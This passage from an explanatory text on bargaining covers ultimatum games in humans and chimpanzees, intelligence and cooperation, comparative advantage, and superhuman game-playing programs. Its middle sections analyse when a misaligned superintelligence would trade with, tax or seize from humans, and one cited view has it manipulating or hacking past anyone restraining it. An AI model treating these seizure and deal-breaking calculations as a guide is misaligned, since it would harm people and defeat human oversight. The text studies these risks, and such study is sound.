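In the ultimatum game from the last section, a responder who rejects the proposer's offer leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer should offer the smallest possible amount and the responder should accept it. People don't usually play like that. *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) reports that human proposers typically offer 40–50% and responders routinely reject offers below 20%.

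Most of the early evidence came from university students. To find out whether other people behave the same way, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran the ultimatum game and two similar games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a shorter report on the project, says the prediction that people would play selfishly failed in every society, though in different ways. Groups that traded more in markets and whose way of life rewarded working together cooperated more in the games.

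Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, describe two contrasting human groups. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales together, offered 58% of the stake on average. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, made very low offers, and responders often rejected them. Henrich and Silk (2013), in *Interpretative problems with chimpanzee ultimatum game*, point out that people in many of the smallest societies make low offers and rarely reject any.

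None of these explanations involves intelligence. Human groups range from very generous to fairly selfish, apparently because of how they live, so a group's intelligence alone would be little help in predicting its offers.

### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

Jensen and colleagues gave 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig a simplified version of the game. The proposer saw two trays, each holding ten raisins already divided between the two animals, and pulled one of them halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way so that both could eat. If the responder did nothing for a minute, the experimenter took the food away. One tray always held 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other held 5–5, 2–8, 10–0 or another 8–2, depending on the game.

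Humans reject an 8–2 split most often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, and hardly ever when the only alternative was 10–0. Chimpanzees rejected it 5% of the time when the alternative was 5–5 and 14% when it was 10–0, but the differences between games were too small to be reliable. Chimpanzee proposers chose 8–2 over 5–5 in 75% of trials.

The responders therefore came closer than humans to the selfish prediction, but the proposers weren't especially good at getting raisins. When proposers could choose between 8–2 and 10–0, they picked 10–0 in 46% of trials, and responders refused 44% of those offers. On average, a 10–0 offer earned the proposer 5.6 raisins, while an 8–2 offer in the same game earned 6.9.

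Proctor and colleagues objected that the apes had to work a complicated device with food in view, and that they could refuse only by sitting still. They cited an experiment in which humans who had to wait to refuse an offer also accepted most offers. In their own version, the proposer picked one of two tokens. One was worth 3 pieces of food for each player, and the other was worth 5 for the proposer and 1 for the partner. All four chimpanzee proposers chose the equal token more often when the partner had to hand it to the experimenter than when the partner had no say. Children aged three to five showed a similar shift.

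However, no chimpanzee or child refused an offer in that experiment. Henrich and Silk replied that nobody had taught the players that they could refuse, so the proposers may have been confused rather than fair. In two of the three chimpanzee pairs, the proposers' choices were no different from random picks, so the claim about fairness depends on a single pair.

In *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues cut the wait to 15 seconds and tested six chimpanzees. Responders still accepted every offer above zero, so the long wait probably doesn't explain the earlier result. They also accepted 58% of offers of nothing, which left them no worse off than refusing would have. Proposers were no more generous when the partner could refuse than when it couldn't.

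### Apes with a fallback

Apes do refuse food when they have a better option. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) tested six chimpanzees and three bonobos. In half the trials, the proposer chose between a 5–1 split of rewards in its own favor and a 3–3 split. In some sessions, the responder could refuse the offer and take 2 rewards from a separate compartment, which left the proposer with nothing.

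When responders had this fallback, proposers less often chose the option that was best for themselves. Responders also took the fallback more often after a selfish offer. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the proposers were probably reacting to earlier refusals rather than anticipating new ones. Human responders with a good alternative also reject more offers and demand more.

Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment, *Chimpanzees' understanding of social leverage*, chimpanzees could take a safe 2 rewards or hold out for 3, which they would get only if a partner gave way. They took the safe option in 92% of trials. But Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024), in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, found that offers rose over time when two proposers competed for one responder. Chimpanzees seem to respond to a partner's alternatives but don't always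 make good use of their own.

### Chimpanzees and matching games

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) tested chimpanzees on a game of pure conflict similar to matching pennies. Two chimpanzees sat at touch screens, and each pressed left or right. The Matcher won food if they pressed the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they didn't. The experimenters ran three versions of the game, changing only what the Matcher could win.

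Oddly, the theory predicts that this should change the Mismatcher's behaviour but not the Matcher's. Suppose a match on the left earns the Matcher 3 and a match on the right earns 1. If the Mismatcher pressed both sides equally often, the Matcher would always press left, and the Mismatcher could then win every time by pressing right. In equilibrium, the Matcher gains nothing by favouring a side, so the Mismatcher must press right 75% of the time (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1).

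In the three versions, the theory predicted that Mismatchers would press right in 50%, 75% and 80% of trials. The chimpanzees did so in 50%, 73% and 79%. Humans played only the last version, and their choices differed from the prediction by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees.

The comparison wasn't perfect. The chimpanzees played in mother-child pairs and had used touch screens in other experiments, while the human players were strangers who could not talk to each other. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, although the gap remained when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 rounds.

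Martin and colleagues think the chimpanzees did better because they adjusted more strongly to their opponent's past choices. This resembles the simple learning method described earlier, which works in matching pennies even for players who don't know what an equilibrium is. Playing close to the theory is therefore weak evidence of sophisticated reasoning.

Chimpanzees came closer to theory than humans did in both kinds of game, the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence brought behaviour closer to theory. These results don't show that intelligence pushes behaviour away from theory either, because two species are too few to establish a trend, and humans and chimpanzees also differ in language, norms and social life.

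The selfish prediction in the ultimatum game also assumes that players want only money or food. Someone who would rather have nothing than accept an insulting $2 maximises their utility by refusing it, so the human responders may have been no less rational than the chimpanzees. Most bargaining also rewards coordination, and Martin and colleagues expect humans to do better than other species in games that reward it, where language helps.

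### Intelligence and cooperation among humans

Comparing humans with each other avoids some of these problems. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 1959 to 2003. The sample was 36 studies of US college students, according to *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017), a blog post about the paper. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, a test that many American universities use for admissions. The comparison is between schools, which may differ in much besides intelligence.

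Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a more direct test. They formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to the working version, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the groups began with similar rates of cooperation, which then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. When each game was likely to end sooner, intelligence made no difference.

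The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why the length of the game matters. Suppose Bob cooperates until Alice defects, and then defects forever. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, the game lasts four rounds on average. Cooperating throughout gives Alice 2 per round, for an average total of 8. Defecting from the start gives her 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 6. If the chance is only 25%, cooperating gives her about 2.7 on average and defecting gives her about 3.3.

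The students in the more intelligent groups may have been better at seeing what would benefit them in the long run. *Cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post, quotes an estimate that low scorers played "always defect" more than half of the time and high scorers almost never did. This explanation also fits the laboratory study *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, since a one-shot game has no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded.

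More intelligent people do not necessarily play closer to equilibrium. In *Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel (2014) had pairs of people play ten rounds. In theory, two selfish and perfectly rational players who both know which round is the last should defect in it, whatever happened before. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. But pairs with higher average scores on an intelligence test departed further from this prediction by cooperating more, and earned somewhat more as a result.

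### Intelligence and the division of gains

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players don't have to agree on how to divide the gains. Experiments on negotiation are more relevant to how such agreements are reached, but their results are less consistent. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein's meta-analysis of many studies, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, found that cognitive ability helps predict negotiation outcomes, contrary to a long-standing view that individual differences matter little.

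But a later experiment, *Sense and sensibility*, had participants play an employee and a recruiter, and found no relation between general mental ability and the outcome. Participants who were better at recognising emotions reached deals with a higher total value, and their counterparts gained more individually. As we saw with Alice and Bob, being good at finding deals isn't the same as taking a large share.

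In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they learned about each other's intelligence, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability.

Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like the two people arranging a meeting in the last section. When the two players' payoffs from agreeing were fairly similar, disclosing the players' intelligence to both of them made coordination worse, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Battle of the Sexes is closer to the demand game than the prisoner's dilemma is.

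### Extending a line beyond the data

The strongest evidence for a trend is that more intelligent people cooperate more when a game is likely to go on for long enough. We can't extend this trend upwards indefinitely. If we take Jones's result as 6 percentage points per 100 SAT points, and assume that students at a school with an average score of 1,000 cooperate half the time, a straight line reaches 100% cooperation at a score of about 1,830 and predicts impossible rates above that. The trend must stop being linear at some point, but the data don't show where.

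Statisticians have a formula for how much less certain a prediction becomes as we move away from the data. For a straight line fitted to n observations, the typical error in predicting a new one is

s × √(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1)),

where s is the typical distance of observations from the line, and z is how many standard deviations the new case lies from the average. With 36 observations, the error at 20 standard deviations is about three and a half times the error at the average. That sounds manageable, but the formula assumes that the true relationship is a straight line all the way up.

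Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperation rises in a straight line from 50% among people with an IQ of 90 to 70% among people with an IQ of 130. A curve that peaks at an IQ of 150 and then falls could pass through the same two points and differ from the line by at most 2.5 percentage points between them. A small experiment couldn't distinguish the two. But at an IQ of 190, cooperation would be 100% on the line and 62.5% on the curve.

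A curve of this kind is plausible, since more capable players might at some point gain more by forcing their preferred outcome than by cooperating. There is also no reason to think an IQ-like number could describe a superhuman AI. Intelligence tests can't distinguish between people who answer every question correctly, and an AI could be far better than humans at logic but worse at guessing what its counterpart will accept.

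### What an analogy needs

A finding about humans or apes gives us reason to expect the same of AIs only if AIs share its cause and nothing else cancels the effect. Similar behaviour isn't enough to show a shared cause. A chimpanzee and a person may both accept 2 raisins out of 10 for different reasons, and the person may refuse the same offer if the proposer could have offered a 5–5 split instead.

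The effect of a fallback passes this test fairly well. An ape that can take 2 rewards elsewhere has a reason to turn down 1, and so does any negotiator that prefers more to less and can compare its options. It doesn't need a sense of fairness or a human brain. Many of the other findings depend on features of human or ape life that AIs may not share:

- *Evolved and learned fairness.* Human responders often refuse low offers because the offers seem unfair, and proposers offer more partly because they expect this. People are more likely to reject a low offer from a person than from a computer, as Bueno-Guerra and colleagues note. AIs might acquire a similar attitude from their training, or have none.
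- *Reputation.* The Hadza normally share food partly for fear of exclusion from the group, and Proctor and colleagues suggest that the game weakens this fear, which may explain the low offers. The cooperation that Proto and colleagues observed also depends on players' remembering what a partner did, which is harder if an AI can return under a new name.
- *Bodies.* Jensen and colleagues found that chimpanzees sometimes accepted offers of nothing because they couldn't stop themselves from pulling. Hunger and anger may also affect the results with apes and humans, but there is no reason to expect either in an AI.
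- *Slow speech and action.* People accept worse offers when refusing means a long wait, but a wait of a few milliseconds might not matter to an AI. The differences that Proto and colleagues found took time to develop within the experiment, while AIs could play millions of practice rounds before they met.
- *Inability to copy oneself.* The clever people who defected in a one-shot game were playing against someone else, so they lacked the reason to cooperate that an AI has when it faces an exact copy of itself.
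- *Inability to show one's reasoning.* The players in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues learned about a partner's intelligence but couldn't inspect the partner's plans. If they could have, the more intelligent players might have trusted the others more in the prisoner's dilemma. It is less clear that this would have helped in Battle of the Sexes, since readable code didn't help the two people arranging a meeting.

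## Comparisons between unequal parties

People mostly use comparisons to predict whether a far more capable AI would bargain with humans at all, and these comparisons support opposite answers. Humans don't trade with ants, and many farmers sold their horses for slaughter once they had tractors. But rulers who could have taken everything their subjects owned have often only taxed them, and European colonists both traded with Native Americans and drove them off their land. A comparison supports a prediction only if what made the stronger side trade, tax or take would also apply to AIs, so we need to identify that cause.

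### Hamburgers and cat videos

The usual argument for trade is *comparative advantage*, an idea from the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, as long as its lead is bigger for some goods than for others.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, describes a human who needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the human spends 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video instead of 20.

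Both would gain at any other price between one and four hamburgers, so they still have to bargain over the price. They can both gain because the AI is 2,000 times as efficient as the human at making hamburgers but only 500 times as efficient at making videos. If it were 500 times as efficient at both, no price would make both parties better off.

The theorem compares trading with not trading. *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another forum post, points out that this comparison assumes each side owns itself and is free to refuse. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want to divide the production of wine and cloth efficiently between the two countries, but the Portuguese might not benefit. Their disagreement point would be much worse than in Ricardo's model, because people who refuse the dictator may die, while a country that refuses to trade supports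 itself.

The AI could also take the human's energy. It could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human spends on one. Suppose the human has enough energy to make 100 videos a day. Buying all of them for two hamburgers each saves the AI 1,000 joules, but seizing the energy would give it 1,000,000. If the world lasted only one day, and the AI would lose only that day's trade if it failed, it should try whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. In the post, the AI would try even at 1 in 50,000, which seems to ignore the lost trade. Either way, the gains from trade are too small to protect the human. The post adds that countries are less tempted to invade each other, because much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which are costly to rebuild and take over afterward.

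Even an AI that never stole might not pay enough for humans to live on. It won't give more than four hamburgers for a video, because it could make the video itself with the 20 joules it takes to make those hamburgers. If the human had to compete with the AI to buy energy, the 10,000 joules the human needs to make a video would cost far more than the video was worth. Charles Dillon's post *on comparative advantage and agi* argues more generally that comparative advantage guarantees humans something useful to do but doesn't guarantee that they will flourish.

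More optimistic writers usually claim less than their critics suppose. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues only that humans might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes. Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage* predicts that a shortage of computing power will force machines to specialise, leaving humans work that requires judgment and physical presence. Both could be right about an economy in which AIs obey the law, but neither explains why a superintelligence would have to obey it.

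### Ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, looking for leaks inside walls, and keeping other insects off crops. People who use the title phrase usually mean that ants are too weak and useless to be worth paying, but she estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day and might work for $5 worth of sugar. A colony that size could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria each day for less than a human cleaner would charge.

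Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. If we could tell them that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AIs will be able to talk to us, so she thinks the comparison fails on the most important point. She also sees a difference that is worse for humans. Ants can do many things that we can't, but there may eventually be nothing that humans can do better than AIs.

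Critics reply that ants also lack the memory and flexibility to do most of the jobs on Grace's list, even if we could describe the jobs to them. An AI might have a similar problem with us if it wanted work that we couldn't understand. This is plausible for some kinds of work, but Grace's honey example shows that a useful deal can be very simple.

Dogs are a harder case for Grace. People can communicate with dogs quite well, and dogs will do things in return for food. But humans mostly own dogs instead of trading with them, and decide what they eat, where they live and whether they breed. So communication makes a deal possible without giving the stronger side a reason to offer good terms.

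### Horses

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) asks why the theory did so little for draft horses after engines arrived. Horses must still have had a comparative advantage at something, but the US horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to a commenter on *why comparative advantage does not help horses*, who gives no source. The same commenter says the population has since recovered to about 6.65 million and suggests that people now keep horses because they enjoy riding.

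That post answers that horses never agreed to work for their owners and couldn't leave, so the theory did not apply to them. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives an economic answer. Engines outperformed horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, so horses had little left to specialise in. Engines also made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep.

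Tabarrok expects humans to do better than horses did. AIs are much further ahead of us at some tasks than at others, like the AI that is better at making hamburgers than at making videos. Humans can also use new technology to produce more, whereas horses couldn't use tractors. And he expects humans to own the AIs and spend much of the profit on things that other humans make.

Tabarrok's argument about ownership is important, but it concerns wages in an economy that humans still control, so it doesn't apply to an AI that can ignore its owners. He also accepts that his argument could fail if robots came to resemble human workers closely without adding much to technological progress or income. The example of horses is therefore a good warning about being replaced, but we can learn little about negotiation from it, because nobody ever had to negotiate with horses.

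### Colonists and Native Americans

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky denies that Ricardo's law shows Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. *why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects him slightly, arguing that the law does imply Europeans could gain from peaceful trade, but that they might have gained even more by taking the land.

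Europeans in North America both traded with Native Americans and took from them. They bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, and colonial Massachusetts for a time accepted Native shell beads as legal money. Colonists also bought some land and seized a great deal more. A prediction that the stronger side would simply trade, or simply take, would have described only part of the relationship.

How much colonists needed the local people depended on what they wanted. Fur traders needed people who knew how to trap animals and were willing to go on doing so, while settlers who wanted fields could use the land without the people who lived there. The balance of power also changed over time. A group that respects its neighbours' property while they are strong may stop when they become weak, which is again Fearon's commitment problem.

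An AI might similarly want human labour at first and the land and energy that humans use later.

### Rulers and subjects

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, builds a much more encouraging model. In it, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. Thompson asks when it would stop short of taking everything.

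In the simplest version, humans can punish theft. If they would lose less by punishing the AI than from the theft itself, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals. Humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes only part of the zinc to keep them from leaving. This assumes that the rival takes less and that the AIs do not collude. If AIs merge as easily as Dai predicts, humans will have no rival to move to.

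Next, Thompson removes the rivals. The AI can seize everything at once, which gives it S in the first year but only s in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can tax them moderately and collect T every year. If δ is its discount factor, it prefers to tax when

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that seizing everything brings the AI 100 units of zinc this year and 20 in each later year, while taxing brings in 50 every year. The AI then taxes if δ is at least 50/80, or 0.625. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan, though an AI facing early replacement might not be.

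The AI in this version never trades, because taxing always gains it more than buying. Humans get nothing in return for the tax and have no choices to make. Thompson adds that the same logic fits slavery, where an owner feeds and educates slaves as far as this raises their output. So the model is more an argument against total plunder than a prediction of bargaining.

It also assumes that the AI needs humans to produce the zinc. Suppose it could put its own machines in the mines and get 80 units a year. Seizing everything would then bring in 100 units this year and 80 a year afterwards, which beats a tax of 50 however patient the AI is. A more patient AI would have even more reason to seize everything, because it would care more about the extra 30 units in each later year. Thompson's defence is that the AI would have better uses for its time than mining zinc. This argument again relies on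 comparative advantage, and it fails if the AI needs few resources to build more mining machines.

In the last version, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans and no long-term interest in them. If they produce a lot of zinc, it will take it all. So they produce only what they need for themselves, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It does so if

β ≥ I/E,

where β is its discount factor while it waits for the zinc, E is the value of the trade to it, and I is what it gets by ignoring humans and doing something else. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring them is worth 8, it pays in advance when β is at least 0.8. Thompson bases this on work by the economist Peter Leeson about banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

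This is the only version in which an AI that humans can't punish chooses to trade. It works because humans have some leverage, since they can refuse to produce more than they need. But as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, a superintelligence might force people to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That is true within the model, but an AI that could replace humans might take everything even if it were very patient.

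### Contracts with AIs

Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib want to create the conditions for trade before AIs become too strong. They argue that humans and misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with ours, will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best option is to permanently disable or destroy the other.

One proposal is to give AIs some of the legal rights that companies have, namely the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI that can make and enforce contracts can make a long series of small, profitable deals with humans, and it would lose future deals if it started a war. A right not to be harmed needlessly, which some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

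This is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the victim of a betrayal has to survive to punish it. An AI that could disable humanity in a single attack would not need to worry about how humans would treat it afterwards. So the proposal is more convincing for AIs that humans could still seriously hurt.

A reader asked whether AIs with property rights would end up owning everything. Salib replied that humans could live very well on a small share of a vastly larger economy. He gave the example of an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers but which is short of computing power. It might use all its chips to search for primes and have humans look after its servers, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine it could develop easily.

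The reader objected that an AI can make new workers, which countries in ordinary trade models can't do. Cheap robots could look after the servers without using chips that the AI needs elsewhere. Salib accepted that there are no guarantees and that the result depends on what the AI is short of. For example, an AI short of energy may doom humans if covering the Earth with solar panels is by far the cheapest way to get more, but humans may be fine if fusion reactors in space are almost as cheap.

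### Decision theory and weak parties

Another hope is based on *logical decision theory*, which builds on the acausal reasoning described earlier. Some people have concluded that a superintelligence that follows this theory would leave humanity a few stars to honor a bargain it would have been wise to make.

Nate Soares thinks this misunderstands the theory. These agents cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want. If one of them plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and nothing else is at stake, it defects, because the rock will cooperate anyway.

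Suppose a group of humans controls whether to release an AI that wants only paperclips. They inspect it and estimate a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe. They think an expected quarter of the universe is better than what they would get from the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same and planned to betray them. Their choice didn't depend on whether this AI would actually give them half the universe, so it has no reason to do so.

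Unlike these humans, FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will do the same. To make a similar deal, humans would have to understand the AI well enough to tell whether it would keep its word. They would also have to specify what they wanted in terms it couldn't twist. Soares suspects that anyone who could do this could build an AI that was on their side in the first place.

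Soares doesn't think that asking for less would help much, even if the humans asked for only a star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources we could ever reach. He thinks a superintelligence could study the humans closely enough to rule out that their decision depended on its honesty. To justify refusing them even a star system, it would need to be about as sure of this as we are that a fair coin won't land heads 80 times in a row, and Soares thinks it could be.

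He argues convincingly that a strong party's skill at reasoning doesn't entitle a weak party to a share. He also believes a superintelligence would manipulate or hack its way past anyone who tried to hold it back, but that doesn't follow from decision theory. If humans controlled something it needed and could make their decision depend on what it did, the same theory would give it a reason to bargain with them.

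### What a settlement might be worth

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI company Mechanize, expects misaligned AIs to prefer a settlement to a war, because war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. Dillon has replied that even if Barnett is right, the deal might be terrible for humans.

Fearon's bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If an AI is 99% sure of defeating humans and would lose 1% of the prize by fighting, it won't accept less than 98%, so humans can get at most 2%. As its chance of winning approaches certainty, the most humans can get falls toward the share the AI would lose by fighting.

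Barnett has suggested that humans might still live well on a very small share of resources. Dillon doubts that such a share would be enough at first. Housing 8 billion people at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses another 34%. Humans might need only a tiny share of the resources in space, but until an AI gets there, humans would occupy much of what it could use.

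Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big* is about a later stage, when an AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose very little by leaving a gap for us. He compares asking for that gap to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and notes that the man would say no. The comparison shows that people don't grant requests merely because the requests are small. But when a request is this small, a very small benefit to the AI, or a very small risk of retaliation, would be enough to change its answer.

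Barnett also argues that the usual causes of war don't clearly apply here. For example, an AI could demonstrate its strength, making humans less likely to misjudge it. Dillon answers that a demonstration might use up resources or give away an advantage. He also worries that the AI's promises would become harder to trust as it grew stronger, because each year it would have less to lose by breaking them. One possible remedy is a device that would automatically destroy something the AI valued if it attacked. Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century.

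### Putting the variables together

These comparisons disagree about the outcome, but most of them involve the same few quantities. Suppose a stronger party gets T a year from dealing with a weaker one. It could instead try to take everything. The attempt costs K and succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, the stronger party gets R a year from what it took, and if it fails, it gets nothing. With a discount factor of δ, taking is better when

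q × R − T > (1 − δ) × K.

Three things make a deal more likely. If the weaker party is hard to replace, R is low compared with T. Leverage, such as the ability to destroy what the stronger party wants, raises K or lowers R. Enforcement by courts, allies or rivals lowers q and raises K.

The values in the formula have to be estimated separately, and small differences in them can change the stronger party's decision. Suppose T is 100, K is 1,000, q is 0.9 and δ is 0.99. If R is 120, the left side is 8 and the right side is 10, so the stronger party makes a deal. If R is 125, the left side is 12.5, so the stronger party attacks. Nobody can estimate R for a superintelligence to within a few per cent, or even say with confidence whether it would be larger than T.

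Comparing humans to horses assumes that AIs will be able to replace us cheaply, while comparing us to taxpayers assumes that they won't. We can't tell which assumption is right from the history of horses and taxpayers, because the answer depends on what AIs will want, what they will be able to build, and how much humans will still control when the question comes up.

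## Observations of superhuman game-playing systems

Nobody can yet check how superhuman minds would treat humans. But in a few games, people argued for years about what better-than-human play would look like and then built programs that played at that level, so we can compare their expectations with how the programs played.

Three of the four things one might predict about a negotiation carry over to chess, Go and poker: the exact moves, the score (which takes the place of the division), and how the score changes with conditions. The fourth, whether the parties agree, doesn't apply because the players have nothing to agree on. The board game Diplomacy is a better test for our purposes because its players have to work together to win.

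### Go and chess

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee expected to lose one game at most, but AlphaGo won 4–1. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, as a complete surprise to both Lee and the commentators.

This is a good example of Vingean uncertainty, since someone who knew that AlphaGo was stronger could have predicted the result without being able to predict the move. But Lee didn't know that it was stronger. The argument that we can foresee results assumes we know the difference in skill, which people misjudged in this case.

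Human experts can learn to find some of these systems' unfamiliar moves. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues searched its internal workings for concepts, which they defined as patterns of activity that go with a particular kind of plan. They kept those that seemed new to human chess and could be taught to another program. They gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blog post, the four were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

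Experts can learn to predict some of a superhuman player's moves by studying concepts extracted from its internals. But the study tested only four experts, and its method selected concepts for being teachable, so we can't estimate from it how much of AlphaZero's play nobody could learn.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think the unteachable part could be large. The researchers looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

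### Two-player poker

Programs have now tested some of the advice that poker players have recorded. The simplest version of poker that people play competitively is heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players and fixed bet sizes. In 1997, the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker. Researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em in 2015. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) quote the failed forecast in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended account of that work.

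Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. After each round of play, it calculated how much better it would have done with each choice it had passed up, and it then made the better choices more often. This took 200 computers 68.5 days. The result is so close to an equilibrium that even an opponent who knew its whole strategy would gain at most 0.986 big blinds per 1,000 hands over the result of perfect play. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the unit of stakes.)

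Bowling and colleagues call heads-up limit Texas hold'em "essentially" solved because the remaining flaw in their program, Cepheus, is too small for anyone to detect in a lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would complete about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has one of about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 big blinds per 1,000 hands. To be 95% confident that Cepheus was imperfect, the player would need an edge about 1.64 times as large, or just over 1 big blind per 1,000 hands.

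In no-limit poker, players can bet almost any amount, and the two-player version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in the same way. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that works out a strategy for a simplified version of the game and fills in the details during play. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and won by 147 big blinds per 1,000 hands, whereas professionals often aim to win about 50 from a weaker player.

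Libratus used no records of human play and made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' habits. Each night, it worked out replies to the bet sizes they had used most that were missing from its simplified version of the game, but these replies were meant to be sound against any opponent. It won mainly by playing close to an equilibrium while the humans made mistakes.

### Why any equilibrium will do

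Theory gave good guidance here because two-player poker is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Suppose such a game has two equilibria, X and Y, and Alice wins x on average in X and y in Y.

1. In X, Bob is already making his best reply to Alice. Because her loss is his gain, nothing else he could do would leave her with less. So if Alice plays her part of X, she gets at least x, whatever Bob does.
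2. In Y, Alice is already making her best reply to Bob. So if Bob plays his part of Y, she gets at most y, whatever she does.
3. If Alice plays her part of X while Bob plays his part of Y, she gets at least x and at most y. So x can't be larger than y.
4. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that y can't be larger than x, so the two are equal.

Every equilibrium therefore gives Alice the same average score, so she doesn't need to know which one Bob has in mind. In the demand game she does, because demands from different equilibria can add up to more than the amount being divided.

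In two-player poker, theory can predict the average score between perfect players. Bowling and colleagues used Cepheus to calculate that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 big blinds per 1,000 hands on average. Theory also correctly predicts that a player who gets closer to equilibrium becomes harder to beat. It doesn't predict the exact moves, because different equilibria may involve different play and a good player often has to randomise.

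The guarantee covers only equilibrium play, and a superhuman system may not play an equilibrium. AI systems beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat the systems after gaining experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the systems' training methods weren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

A program can do well against strong opponents and still have large weaknesses. The 2009 poker program Hyperborean lost only 19 big blinds per 1,000 hands to Cepheus, but an opponent designed to exploit its mistakes could have won 441.

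### Six-player poker

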